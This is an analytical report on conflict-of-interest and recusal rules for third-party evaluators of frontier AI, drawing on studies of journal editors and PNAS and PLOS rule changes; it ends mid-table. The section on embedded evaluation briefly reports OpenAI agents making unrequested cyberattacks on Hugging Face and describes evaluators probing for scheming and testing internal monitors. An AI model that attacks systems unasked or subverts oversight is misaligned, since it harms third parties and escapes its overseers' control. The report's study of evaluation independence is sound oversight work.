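# Recusal and disclosure rules for third-party evaluators of frontier AI models: does publishing a conflict policy change behaviour?

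## Conflict rules and the evaluators they apply to

Third-party evaluators of AI are outside organisations that test a developer's models or review its safety claims. They work mostly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, which only a handful of companies build. AI companies and safety officials describe their research community as small and close-knit (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*), and evaluators often share staff, funders and past projects with the companies they test. Some evaluators now publish conflict-of-interest policies, which state which relationships staff must declare and what happens after that. Testing whether such a policy changes behaviour means measuring whether staff declare more of their relationships once it exists, and whether they step aside more often. The best measurements so far come from scientific journals, where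 researchers counted how often editors handled their own collaborators' papers before and after a change of rules.

In November 2026, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming (covertly working against their developers' intentions), announced that six of its staff would spend four months inside OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. They would investigate, among other things, whether OpenAI's training gives models an incentive to subvert human control. The announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), also listed earlier joint work with OpenAI, including a September 2025 paper that stress-tested OpenAI's training against scheming. Suppose one of the six had written that paper with OpenAI researchers fourteen months earlier. It would not be improper for that person to evaluate OpenAI's training, and the joint paper may be why they are good at the job. But an unfavourable finding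 would embarrass former colleagues and could cast doubt on the evaluator's own published work. Apollo would have to decide whether to tell its readers about the paper, and whether the evaluator should work on the training question at all.

### Ties, conflicts and what people do about them

A tie is a past or present relationship between a judge and the party judged, such as joint work, employment, money, family or a pending job offer. It becomes a conflict of interest when it could sway the judge, or when a reasonable outsider would think it could. Public bodies commonly include that outsider's view in their definitions. *Conflicts of interest*, guidance from Britain's public research funder, UKRI, covers relationships that influence someone's judgement, could influence it, or only appear to. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes a test based on the same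 idea from METR, a nonprofit evaluator. Staff write down the full details of a potential conflict, imagine publishing them, and ask whether a reasonable person outside METR would have materially less trust in the assessment.

Researchers can measure the effect of a rule better by counting ties than by counting conflicts. Anyone can check whether two people have written a paper together, but honest people can disagree about whether that tie amounts to a conflict.

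People can disclose a tie privately, to the organisation that assigns the work, or publicly, where readers of the result can find it. Under UKRI's *Declaration of interests guidance for assessors reviewers and panellists*, the funder's staff record the conflicts they can identify, then give assessors the chance to report any others to them privately. Transluce, a nonprofit lab that evaluates AI models, discloses publicly in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. Private disclosure lets a manager change who does the work, but readers of a public disclosure can only discount the result.

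Recusal means stepping aside from a decision because of a conflict of interest. Stanford University's *APB Conflict of Interest Guidelines* (2024) require a biosafety panel member with a conflicting interest to tell the chairs and leave the room for the discussion and the vote. Staff record the recusal in the minutes. If other members need information from the conflicted member, that person may stay for the presentation of the project but must leave before the discussion starts.

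Organisations also use milder safeguards. Under the conflict policy of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, the legal team reviews staff disclosures and chooses a remedy based on how serious the conflict is and whether other reviewers are available. The conflicted person may only have to tell the other people who approve the grant. In more serious cases, an independent reviewer evaluates the grant, or the conflicted person leaves the investigation.

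Most rules cover only ties from a set period, called the lookback window, and its length varies a good deal. The journal PNAS treats competing interests as relevant if they occurred in the 48 months before an author submitted the manuscript. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) cites this rule to show how ordinary such windows are. In the Apollo case, a 12-month window would have missed the September 2025 paper by the time the pilot began, while a 48-month window would cover it until September 2029.

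### The declaration rate and the action rate

Two fractions capture what a policy does to behaviour:

- declaration rate = ties declared ÷ ties that exist
- action rate = ties acted on ÷ ties that exist

A tie counts as acted on if it leads to recusal or another safeguard, such as an independent reviewer. For example, an evaluator's staff might have 20 ties in a year to the companies they assess. If staff declare 8 of these ties and 3 lead to recusal, the declaration rate is 40% (8/20) and the action rate is 15% (3/20). The table compares this hypothetical year with three others that might follow a new policy.

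| Situation | Ties that exist | Declared | Acted on | Declaration rate | Action rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the policy | 20 | 8 | 3 | 40% | 15% |
| Staff must fill in a form | 20 | 16 | 3 | 80% | 15% |
| Managers search for ties and reassign people | 20 | 8 | 9 | 40% | 45% |
| The evaluator takes on more companies | 40 | 12 | 6 | 30% | 15% |

A compulsory form doubles the declaration rate here but leaves the action rate unchanged, because nobody acts on the extra forms. The same people do the same work, although readers may still benefit if the evaluator publishes the declarations. Managers who look up people's past papers and jobs themselves can raise the action rate without raising the declaration rate, because they can move someone to another project without a declaration. The action rate can then exceed the declaration rate. UKRI works partly in this way, since its staff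 do not invite assessors whose conflicts they already know about.

When the evaluator takes on more companies, staff declare a smaller share of their ties than before and recuse themselves over the same share. An annual report that gave only the totals would appear to show progress, because declarations rise from 8 to 12 and recusals double.

An evaluator's own files can supply the 8 and the 3, but not the 20, which is the total number of ties. Eight declarations would cover every tie if only 8 existed, but only a tenth of them if there were 80, so calculating the declaration rate requires a count of ties from some source other than the declarations. The published literature is such a source for co-authorship, and public career histories may serve for past employment, but there is hardly anything for friendships and unannounced job talks. If an organisation lengthens its lookback window from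 24 to 48 months, the number of ties under the rule immediately rises, and the declaration rate can fall even though nobody has become less candid.

### What a journal editor does and what an evaluator does

The evidence is best for journals because outsiders can count conflicts without relying on declarations. A handling editor picks reviewers for a submitted paper, reads their reports and often decides whether the journal accepts it. Many handling editors are working scientists, so they receive submissions from colleagues at their own university and from recent co-authors. Some journals recommend recusal in that situation and others require it, as Liu, AlShebli and Rahwan (2023) note in *Current policies governing editorial conflicts of interest are ineffective*. They analysed half a million papers from six publishers that name the handling editor. An outsider can identify an editor's recent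 collaborators from the editor's name, the authors' names and everyone's publication records.

A third-party evaluator reports on a model, but the developer decides whether to release it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes the purpose of such work as providing additional evidence for claims about critical capabilities and safety measures. METR's check of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.1 shows roughly what an ordinary pre-release evaluation involves. According to METR (2026), Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and made one employee available for interview. METR also ran a few of its own tests during ten business days of access to the model. The agreement was unpaid. Unlike scientific authors, who cannot edit the decision on their paper, Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft summary before METR signed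 off on the final text.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) appears in the events of 2026 more often than any other evaluator. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It is funded mainly by donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses significant free access to their models. METR says it mitigates conflicts of interest where possible and discloses the rest in its reports. Apollo Research and Transluce do comparable work on model behaviour. Goodfire, a company, analyses the internal workings of models, and SecureBio specialises in biological risks. The consulting firm Accenture recently entered the field through its AI business, Faculty. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations, has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations.

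### Embedded evaluation in 2026

Until the autumn of 2026, evaluators mostly examined models from outside, though METR had already worked more closely with Anthropic. It had reviewed Anthropic's reports on sabotage risk since October 2025, and earlier in 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems to find weaknesses.

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities. One of the reasons was a recent incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, against targets including the AI company Hugging Face. As a first step, Amodei (2026) proposed that every frontier company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of embedded evaluators, who are third-party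 evaluators working inside a developer. They would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Amodei pointed to banking, where supervisors sometimes sit alongside a bank's employees, and committed Anthropic to the step unilaterally. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge the same day.

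Some experienced auditors thought that embedding evaluators in AI companies would itself create ties. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quoted Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo expected auditors with a badge, a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks to find it hard to criticise people who had almost become friends. The law professor Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." Neither had data on embedded AI evaluators, since there were none to study yet. Any rule that relies on a declaration at the start would miss such ties, because they would form during the work.

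The AI Evaluator Forum answered Amodei's proposal on 18 September with an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 people signed in a personal capacity. Among them were the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt. The letter has five conditions, and the first concerns independence. Evaluators should keep full editorial control, and should "disclose and mitigate potential conflicts of interest". At a minimum, no frontier company should own or govern them or have other significant commercial business with them, and no payment should depend on what they find. The remaining conditions call for:

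- several evaluation organisations with differing views and expertise
- openness about methods, findings and the terms of access
- protection from retaliation
- access equal to that of a company's own highly privileged employees.

On personal ties the letter is thin. It has no lookback window, and leaves open who decides whether a conflict has been dealt with.

On the day of the letter, Anthropic also announced a partnership with Accenture in which each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. In the announcement, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic conceded that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

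The first METR team followed within a month. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving the team employee-like access. Anthropic supplied the team's six members with equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Three weeks later, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR exercised its right to tell readers this.

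OpenAI's programme began on 16 November with four organisations, which it named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo would look for covert subversion by models, METR would search for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Transluce would review the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire would monitor and debug training runs, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, according to OpenAI's description reproduced in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

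The access was narrower than Altman had promised. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026), critics said that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that it expected to deepen its relationships with the groups over time.

OpenAI's protocols for the programme include a section on conflict disclosures and cool-off periods (waiting periods between roles). *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives more detail about Transluce's own six-week pilot, in which OpenAI, the company under assessment, must approve each embedded member of staff and can screen them for conflicts of interest. Such screening may keep out someone with links to a rival developer, but OpenAI has much less reason to turn away an assessor who is on good terms with it.

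## How often journal editors handle collaborators' papers, and how fast they accept them

A developer that screens assessors for conflicts could start with their publication records. Liu and colleagues used such records to study how often journal editors handle papers by people they have worked with, and whether they accept those papers faster. They examined half a million papers from the journal PNAS, the engineering society IEEE, and the publishers Frontiers, Hindawi, MDPI and PLOS. They also asked the 30 largest publishers for the names of their handling editors, but few replied and none agreed to provide them.

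### Finding ties in publication records

Liu and colleagues looked up each editor in Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of more than 200 million papers. They accepted a match only if exactly one scientist had that name and worked at that institution in that year, and they dropped papers whose editor they could not identify. They then checked whether the editor had ever published with any author of the new submission. If so, they measured the gap in months:

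Δ = submission date of the new paper − publication date of the joint paper

A collaboration counted as recent if it was no more than 48 months old. The researchers also recorded whether the editor and any author worked at the same institution.

This method misses friendships, failed grant applications and joint papers still in progress when the new submission arrives. It also counts ties that may mean little, such as having both contributed to a paper with 200 authors.

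The number of collaborators' papers found depends heavily on how much of the publication record researchers search. Sarigöl, Garcia and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying the effect of editor–author relations on manuscript handling times*, studied PLOS ONE, a very large open-access journal, and had data only on collaborations published there. Among 82,742 articles, they found 1,067 (1.3%) whose editor had previously published in the journal with one of the authors, and four more whose editor was one of the authors. Liu and colleagues searched the wider literature and found that 4.6% of papers across all the PLOS journals had an editor who had recently collaborated with an author. The two samples cover different journals and years, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much a narrow search misses. Searching only an AI evaluator's own published reports for its ties would likewise miss any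 recorded elsewhere.

### Rates at six publishers

*Governing the Scientific Journals* (Liu, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes the same study, gives the counts for each publisher. Altogether, 4.2% of the papers had an editor who had recently collaborated with an author, and 5.6% had an editor who had either recently collaborated with an author or shared an institution with one. The table lists each publisher's rates next to its rule.

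| Publisher | Papers | Recent collaboration | Shared institution | Either tie | Publisher's lookback window | What the rule tells a conflicted editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNAS | 32,764 | 10.5% | 6.9% | 15.3% | 48 months | must not handle the paper |
| Frontiers | 127,050 | 5.9% | 2.5% | 7.6% | 2 years | consider the conflict first |
| PLOS | 175,240 | 4.6% | 2.0% | 6.1% | 5 years | may step aside |
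| MDPI | 92,803 | 2.0% | 0.9% | 2.6% | 3 years | should decline |
| IEEE | 12,927 | 1.2% | 1.0% | 2.0% | collaboration not mentioned | should decline |
| Hindawi | 82,856 | 1.0% | 0.7% | 1.5% | "recent", with no period | should decline |

Liu and colleagues sorted six publishers' conflict-of-interest rules into three tiers of stringency by the verbs they use. Frontiers and PLOS are in the lowest tier because they ask editors to consider a conflict or offer recusal as an option. IEEE, MDPI and Hindawi recommend against handling papers on which an editor has a conflict, and PNAS forbids it. All six ask editors to disclose conflicts, but none publishes the disclosure with the paper.

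The table counts ties between editors and authors, so it cannot be read as a count of rule breaches. PNAS has the strictest rule and the highest rate, but this does not show that its rule is useless, because its papers go back to 2000 and it had no rule on recent collaborators until 2011. PNAS also does not treat a shared institution as a conflict, so the 6.9% in the shared-institution column broke no rule. Liu and colleagues applied a 48-month window to every publisher, even those whose own window was different. They therefore counted a Frontiers editor whose joint paper was three years old, which Frontiers allows, and left out a PLOS editor whose joint paper was four and a half years old, which PLOS's rule covers.

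PNAS also has a special route that lets members of the US National Academy of Sciences submit papers with reviews from referees they chose themselves. Until 2010, a second route let members arrange the reviews for papers that others had sent them. Liu and colleagues excluded papers from both routes, so these do not explain the high rate. Prestige may be part of the explanation, since the rate rises with the ranking of the editor's university.

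Rates vary more between journals than between publishers. At PLOS Medicine, 24% of papers had one tie or the other, compared with 16% at Frontiers in Pediatrics and 15% at both the Journal of Fungi and PLOS Neglected Tropical Diseases. More than half of all journals had a rate of at least 2%, and nearly 6% had a rate of 10% or more. Of the 20 journals with the highest rates, 16 rank in the top quarter of their fields, so the high rates do not come mainly from weak journals.

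Ties are more common in special issues, which collect papers on a narrow theme, than in normal issues. At Hindawi, 6.68% of papers in special issues had ties, compared with 1% in normal issues. The rates were 9.95% and 4.35% at Frontiers, and 2.77% and 2.01% at MDPI. Hindawi's overall rate is low, but its figures imply that special issues carried about 9% of its papers and nearly 40% of the papers with ties. Reviewing may be laxer in special issues, or a narrow theme may leave few qualified editors who do not know the authors. The rates alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

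In 53% of the papers with a recent collaboration, the editor and author had worked together more than once in the previous four years. In 47% of these papers, their latest joint paper had come out less than a year before the submission. In about two-thirds of the papers with either kind of tie, the editor's tie was to the first or last author, who usually has a larger role in the research than the authors in between.

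### How many ties to expect

Editors will inevitably handle some collaborators' papers, because journals choose editors for their knowledge of a field and people in a field work together. Sarigöl and colleagues tried to estimate how often this would happen by chance. They shuffled the PLOS ONE editors at random among the articles 50 times, keeping the number of articles per editor the same. Editors handled former co-authors' papers 27 times as often in reality as in the shuffled data. When the researchers shuffled the co-authorship links instead, the ratio was 21.

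These ratios exaggerate the problem. A random shuffle can assign a plant geneticist's paper to a cardiologist, who is unlikely to have written anything with the author. A fairer comparison would shuffle editors only within a specialty, and the ratio would probably be much smaller. The Association for Information Systems (2026), whose members edit journals in a fairly small field, has adopted a standard that advises concern about conflict levels that are "higher than expected". Applying it requires a comparison of this kind to estimate the expected level.

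The highest published rates come from business journals, although business had the lowest rate of any field in Liu and colleagues' data, at about 2.7%. Information systems researchers Vitali Mindel and Raffaele Ciriello examined 1,585 articles that two elite business journals published between 2010 and 2024. The 54 academics with at least ten articles each were 2.4% of all contributors but had written or co-written nearly half of the articles. Mindel and Ciriello then searched public records for links between these 54 academics and the editors who had handled their papers.

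Mindel and Ciriello found at least one definite conflict of interest in half of 946 author–editor pairs and a possible one in another 11.6%, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Elite capture’ of top journals prompts ‘gatekeeping’ concerns* (2026). In about 40% of the pairs, each person had accepted the other's papers. Retraction Watch's *‘Elite cohort’ of biz school scholars and editors scratch each others’ backs* covered the study as a preprint in December 2025, and the Journal of Business Ethics has since published it.

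A 50% rate for pairs is not comparable with a 2.7% rate for papers. Mindel and Ciriello looked only at the most prolific authors, and they counted more kinds of tie, including mutual acceptance. Mutual acceptance is ambiguous because if a few dozen people write half the articles in two journals and some of them also edit, they will often handle each other's work even if every decision is fair. Still, Mindel and Ciriello found much lower rates outside the Financial Times' list of 50 journals, which includes both of these journals. Business schools heavily reward publication in the listed journals, in some cases with a bonus of up to 22% of base salary. Ciriello thinks conflicts spread where incentives are strongest and oversight is weakest.

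Two editors in chief of journals on the list gave Retraction Watch opposite reactions. Marc Gruber, who was about to leave the Academy of Management Journal, saw a "deliberate quest to identify some wrongdoing". He thought the researchers should have paid more attention to journals' own conflict guidelines, and said his journal has a clear, formal policy that each handling editor must follow. Kris Byron of the Academy of Management Review called the findings "especially concerning" and warned that authors who believe a journal is rigged will stop submitting to it. Gruber is right that a tie is not a breach if the journal allows it, but having a formal policy does not mean that editors follow it. Mindel and Ciriello also did not name the two journals they studied, so outsiders cannot check the results against those journals' rules.

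### How much faster editors accept collaborators' papers

Frequent ties would matter less if editors treated collaborators like everyone else. Researchers can measure the time from a paper's submission to its acceptance, though they cannot see the editor's reasoning. Liu argues that editors strongly influence this time. Reviewing a paper takes about five hours on average, yet authors can wait months or years for a decision. Much of the wait depends on whether the editor gives the paper priority, picks reviewers who reply and chases the late ones. An editor can also choose reviewers who are likely to be lenient, or overrule their requests for changes.

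Journals work at different speeds, and speeds change over time. Liu and colleagues therefore calculated a relative acceptance delay for each paper:

relative acceptance delay = days from submission to acceptance − average for the same journal and year

If an editor accepts a paper after 90 days at a journal that averaged 130 days that year, the relative delay is −40.

For papers without a recent collaboration, the distribution of delays had a single peak near zero and a standard deviation of about 65 days. For papers with a recent collaboration, it had two peaks, one near zero and the other near −43 days. Liu and colleagues infer that editors handle some of these papers at the usual pace and accept the others about six weeks sooner.

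The 43-day figure is the position of the second peak. It overstates the average advantage because many collaborators' papers moved at the normal speed. In Liu's charts, average relative delays for different groups of collaborators' papers are mostly between zero and about −20 days. Because the standard deviation is 65 days, a single quick acceptance is poor evidence of favouritism.

Sarigöl and colleagues found an advantage of similar size at PLOS ONE. The median time to acceptance was 19 days shorter for papers by the editor's former co-authors than for other papers. In their regression of log handling time, past co-authorship has a coefficient of −0.172, which corresponds to a handling time about 16% shorter.

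Sarigöl and colleagues also looked at editors who handled each other's work. In 330 cases, an editor accepted a paper by someone who had earlier accepted one of the editor's own papers. These papers were accepted 28 days faster than other papers, and 24 days faster than other papers by PLOS ONE editors. The faster the first acceptance, the faster the second tended to be (a correlation of 0.40). An exchange of favours would produce this pattern, but two editors in the same specialty may also share a pool of quick reviewers. They say more direct evidence is needed to conclude that editors trade favours.

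Petersen (2017), in *Quantifying the distribution of editorial power and manuscript decision bias*, studied a different kind of tie at the same journal. "Repeat authors" are those who appear on at least two of the articles that one editor accepted, whether or not they have worked with that editor. They appeared on 13.9% of articles, and editors accepted those articles about 10 days faster than others, against an average wait of 126 days. Petersen compared each article with others the same editor accepted, so differences in speed between editors do not explain the result.

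Repeat authorship resembles the tie that critics of embedded evaluation expect more closely than co-authorship does, because it can develop through the judging itself. But Petersen's measure cannot show that familiarity came before fast acceptance, because it includes a repeat author's first article with an editor, when the two may have been strangers. Fast acceptance could also lead to repeat authorship, since an author whose first paper was accepted quickly has a good reason to submit another.

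### Closer ties and larger teams

If relationships affect the speed of a decision, close relationships should affect it more. Liu and colleagues tested this in three ways:

- Author position: papers moved faster when the editor had worked with the first or last author than when the editor had worked only with someone in the middle of the list.
- Share of authors: the more of a paper's authors had recently worked with the editor, the shorter the delay.
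- Size of the earlier team: the smaller the team in which the editor and author had worked together, the shorter the delay.

All three patterns are in the same direction, but two of them are very weak predictors. The correlation with delay was −0.034 for the share of authors and −0.023 for team size. Squaring these figures shows that the share of authors accounts for about 0.1 per cent of the variation in delay, and team size for about 0.05 per cent.

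Editors accepted papers faster than the journal's norm when they had previously worked with the author in a team of fewer than 20. For teams of 20 or more, Liu and colleagues found no reliable difference at the 1% significance threshold. One of the four large-team groups would have passed a 5% threshold, so the cut-off at 20 is approximate. The cut-off also varied by field, from about six co-authors in computer science, engineering, mathematics and the social sciences to 11 in physics and 21 in biology, chemistry and medicine.

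People in a large consortium may hardly know each other, and some are listed as authors for maintaining shared equipment or data. None of the publishers' rules on recent collaborators distinguishes a paper by three people from one by 300, although only collaboration in small teams was associated with faster acceptance. An exemption for large teams would still leave most ties covered, because about 81% of the recent collaborations were in teams of 20 or fewer. The same question arises in AI, where some technical reports have very long author lists.

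### Favouritism and its rivals

Editors may accept collaborators' papers faster out of favouritism. Other possible reasons are that the papers are better, that the editors know the subject well, or that people they know are easier to deal with.

Quality, as far as citations and downloads measure it, does not explain why papers by editors' former co-authors are accepted faster. Sarigöl and colleagues found that papers with more citations and downloads had spent less time with editors, and that former co-authors' papers attracted slightly more citations, though not more downloads. But the co-authors' advantage remained when the researchers controlled for either measure. Liu and colleagues also found that it remained after controlling for citations and academic field.

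The studies also disagree on whether collaborators' papers are better. Petersen found that repeat authors' papers were cited more than others early in an editor's service, but that this lead shrank and was gone after about three years. Mindel and Ciriello reported in a seminar abstract for the British Academy of Management that papers with conflicts of interest received 24% fewer citations than other papers. Fewer citations would suggest that editors apply lower standards to collaborators, but citations are a crude measure of quality, and an editor has to judge a manuscript years before they accumulate.

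Expertise could explain the difference in speed, because an editor who knows a topic well needs less time to assess a paper and find reviewers. Editors are more likely to have worked with authors whose research resembles their own, so replacing them can also mean losing expertise. Sarigöl and colleagues measured similarity by the overlap between a paper's references and those in the editor's own publications. Similar papers were handled faster, but the editor's co-authors still waited about 16% less after the researchers controlled for similarity, the editor's experience and the number of people the editor and authors had published with. The result on team size also suggests that expertise is not the whole explanation, since two members of a 50-person project often work in the same field, yet neither handles the other's papers measurably faster.

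Easier communication is harder to rule out. An editor who knows the authors may know which reviewers will reply, and the authors may answer queries sooner or guess more accurately what the editor wants in a revision. This would help close collaborators more than distant ones, as favouritism would, so the results on team size and author position fit both explanations. The interval from submission to acceptance also includes the time authors spend on revisions, which the editor does not control. Telling the two explanations apart would require the journals' internal records, including the date of each step and the reviewers' recommendations.

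Favouritism is thus a real possibility where the earlier collaboration was close, but the published studies do not establish it. Liu and colleagues note that their data are observational and warn against accusatory language. Even if editors do favour collaborators, they may only be handling their papers sooner, which is unfair to other authors but less serious than accepting papers that should have been rejected.

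### Rejected papers and invisible recusals

These studies of ties all start from published papers, so they can't show whether editors accept too much of their collaborators' work. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 submissions and editors handle 50 of them for recent collaborators. If editors accept 20% of all submissions, 10 of the 200 published papers (5%) will have a tie. If they accept 40% of their collaborators' papers and 20% of the rest, 20 of the 210 published papers (9.5%) will have one. An outsider who sees only the 9.5% can't tell whether editors were lenient or more collaborators submitted papers.

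The missing data on rejections can also distort the comparison of speeds. Sarigöl and colleagues point out that editors might reject their collaborators' weak papers immediately, so that only the strong, easy cases are published. Authors might also save their best work for editors they know.

Teo (2026), in *Submissions Related to Editors' Research Are More Likely to Succeed*, found that editors at four leading economics journals were less likely to reject a manuscript without review if it was related to their own research. Teo used the referees' reports as separate evidence of quality to estimate whether editors were being lenient or authors were choosing where to send strong papers. The estimates pointed to the authors' choices, and more productive scholars were especially likely to submit work close to an editor's interests. Teo studied closeness of topic, not personal ties, so the result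 does not rule out favouritism by editors who handle their co-authors' papers, but it does weaken any inference of bias from high success rates.

The published record also omits recusals. When an editor steps aside, the journal prints only the replacement's name, so the paper looks like one with no tie. The 10.5% at PNAS is therefore a share of published papers and doesn't directly measure the action rate. Suppose a journal has 1,000 published papers, 100 of which a recent collaborator handled. The published rate is 10% whether editors stepped aside from another 300, which makes the action rate 75% (300/400), or never stepped aside, which makes it zero. A change in the published rate after a journal tightens its rule is more informative than the rate itself.

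## What happened when PNAS and PLOS changed their recusal rules

Three rule changes at PNAS and PLOS allow such a before-and-after comparison. In July 2011 PNAS barred editors from handling papers by people they had worked with in the past 24 months, and in January 2014 it extended the window to 48 months. In May 2015 PLOS introduced milder advice about collaborators from the past 60 months. Liu and colleagues tracked how often editors handled papers by recent collaborators before and after each change. The rate fell after the 2011 ban but stayed well above zero. The researchers detected no effect from the other two changes.

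### The wording before and after

Liu recovered the old rules from pages archived by the Wayback Machine. Until 2008, PNAS's conflict policy covered only financial interests. By May 2009, its instructions stated that people who had co-authored a paper with the author in the past 48 months "should be excluded as referees", but they had no similar rule for editors. The July 2011 text extended the exclusion to editors, replaced "should" with "must" and added people who had held a grant with the author. It also cut the window to 24 months, which loosened that part of the rule for referees. PNAS restored the 48-month window in January 2014.

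PLOS had no explicit rule on editors' collaborators before May 2015, when it began requiring editors to declare competing interests and "if necessary disqualify themselves". It listed having published with an author in the past five years as a common reason for stepping aside. A PLOS editor could therefore declare a joint paper, decide that it didn't matter and handle the submission without breaking the rule, whereas PNAS barred editors from handling a submission if they had a joint paper with an author inside its window.

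### Looking for a jump at the date of the change

Comparing the average rate before a rule with the average afterwards can mislead. If the rate was already falling for some other reason, the second average will be lower even if editors ignored the rule. Regression discontinuity in time avoids this mistake by comparing the trends on either side of the date. Liu and colleagues applied it in four steps:

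1. For each month, they took the published papers submitted in that month and calculated the percentage whose editor had a tie of the kind the new rule covered.
2. They fitted a straight line to the monthly percentages for the five years before the change.
3. They fitted a second line to the five years after it.
4. They compared the heights of the two lines at the date of the change, and then their slopes.

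A single regression does the fitting:

rate = a + b × month + c × policy + d × (month × policy)

"Month" counts months from the change, with negative numbers before it, and "policy" is 0 before the change and 1 after it. The old trend line has slope b and height a at the date of the change. The jump at that date is c, and the change in slope is d. If c is −1.83, the rate dropped by 1.83 percentage points at once. If d is −0.10, the rate fell a further 0.10 points below the old trend each month, or 1.2 points over a year.

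A jump is good evidence that the rule worked if nothing else relevant happened at the same time. Slow changes, such as the growth of research teams, affect the slopes but shouldn't produce a break in a particular month, whereas a new editor in chief or new software for assigning papers might. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on a control group of papers whose editor had worked with an author outside the period the change affected. For the 2011 ban, the editors of these papers had worked with an author 25 to 48 months earlier and could still handle the paper. New software that spread papers more evenly among editors, for example, should lower the rate in both groups, while the ban should mainly lower the rate for newer collaborations.

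The control group can't rule out another event that affected only recent collaborators. The comparison could also understate the ban's effect if the ban made some editors more careful about older collaborators too.

### The 2011 ban at PNAS

The fitted share of papers whose editor had worked with an author in the previous 24 months fell from 10.32% to 8.49% at the date of the ban, a drop of a little under a fifth. If the ban had no effect, a change at least this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time (p = 0.029). The share had been rising before July 2011, and it fell by about 0.5 points a year over the next five years.

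Liu and colleagues then extended the old trend to estimate what would have happened without the ban. Four years on, they put the rate at 6.9% with the ban and 13.3% without it, a difference of 6.4 points. The difference has three parts:

- 1.8 points are the immediate drop, from 10.32% to 8.49%.
- 1.6 points are the decline over the following four years, from 8.49% to 6.9%.
- 3.0 points are a rise from 10.32% to 13.3% that the old trend predicted and that did not happen.

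Nearly half of the estimated effect therefore depends on the assumption that the rate would have kept climbing by about 0.75 points a year. One reason to doubt this is that in 2010 PNAS closed the route through which academy members arranged reviews for other people's papers. Some authors who would have used it may have switched to ordinary submission, where members they knew could still end up as their editors. This could have raised the rate shortly before the ban without continuing to raise it every year. If the rate would have stayed at 10.32% without the ban, the ban's effect after four years is 3.4 points, about half the published estimate.

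If the published forecast is right, the ban kept recent collaborators from handling about 48% of the papers they would otherwise have handled (6.4/13.3). If the flat forecast is right, it was about a third. Either would be a sizeable effect for a change in the wording of a policy.

The result also depends on the bandwidth, the number of months of data on each side of the change. A short bandwidth keeps the comparison close to the change but leaves fewer monthly rates. Liu reports results for the 2011 ban at five bandwidths.

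| Months on each side | Jump (points) | p | Change in slope (points per month) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | −1.83 | 0.029 | −0.10 | <0.001 |
| 54 | −1.84 | 0.036 | −0.10 | 0.001 |
| 48 | −2.15 | 0.024 | −0.10 | 0.010 |
| 42 | −2.27 | 0.023 | −0.11 | 0.011 |
| 36 | −2.10 | 0.065 | −0.09 | 0.157 |

At 36 months, both estimates are about as large as before, but neither passes the usual 5% threshold because the regression has 72 monthly rates instead of 120. Liu and colleagues did not try a shorter period because they would have had too little data to detect an effect. But even three years is long enough for other events to influence the fitted lines, and this risk grows as the data stretch further from July 2011.

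One such event was PNAS's next rule, which took effect in January 2014, only 30 months after July 2011. Even the shortest bandwidth includes that date, and the four-year estimate covers 18 months in which the new 48-month rule was in force. The new rule repeated the ban on collaborators from the past 24 months, and it may have reminded some editors that the ban existed.

In the control group, collaborations 25 to 48 months old, the rate fell by 0.55 points at the same date (p = 0.365) and its slope hardly changed. Liu and colleagues conclude that the ban probably caused the fall in the rate for newer collaborations. This is reasonable, but the contrast is less sharp than it looks from the separate p-values. They ran a separate regression for each group and did not test whether the two drops differed. A rough calculation from their p-values, treating the groups as independent, gives a difference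 of 1.28 points with a p-value of about 0.2, though the slopes differ more clearly.

The change of direction after July 2011 is therefore better evidence than the sudden drop. A standard correction for testing three rule changes lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.017, which the change of direction still meets at the longer bandwidths but the sudden drop does not. A gradual response is also plausible, because editors may have learned of the new wording months or years after the date established by the archived page.

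The rate among published papers could fall without editors stepping aside more often. After the ban, a nervous editor might have kept a collaborator's paper and rejected it, or authors might have sent their work to another journal. Liu and colleagues had no data on rejected papers, so they could not check.

### The 2014 and 2015 changes

For the other two changes, the estimated jumps were small and could easily be due to chance. The table compares them with the 2011 ban, using 60 months of data on each side of each change.

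| Change | Age of the collaborations it affected | Jump (points) | Change in slope (points per month) | Jump in the control group (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
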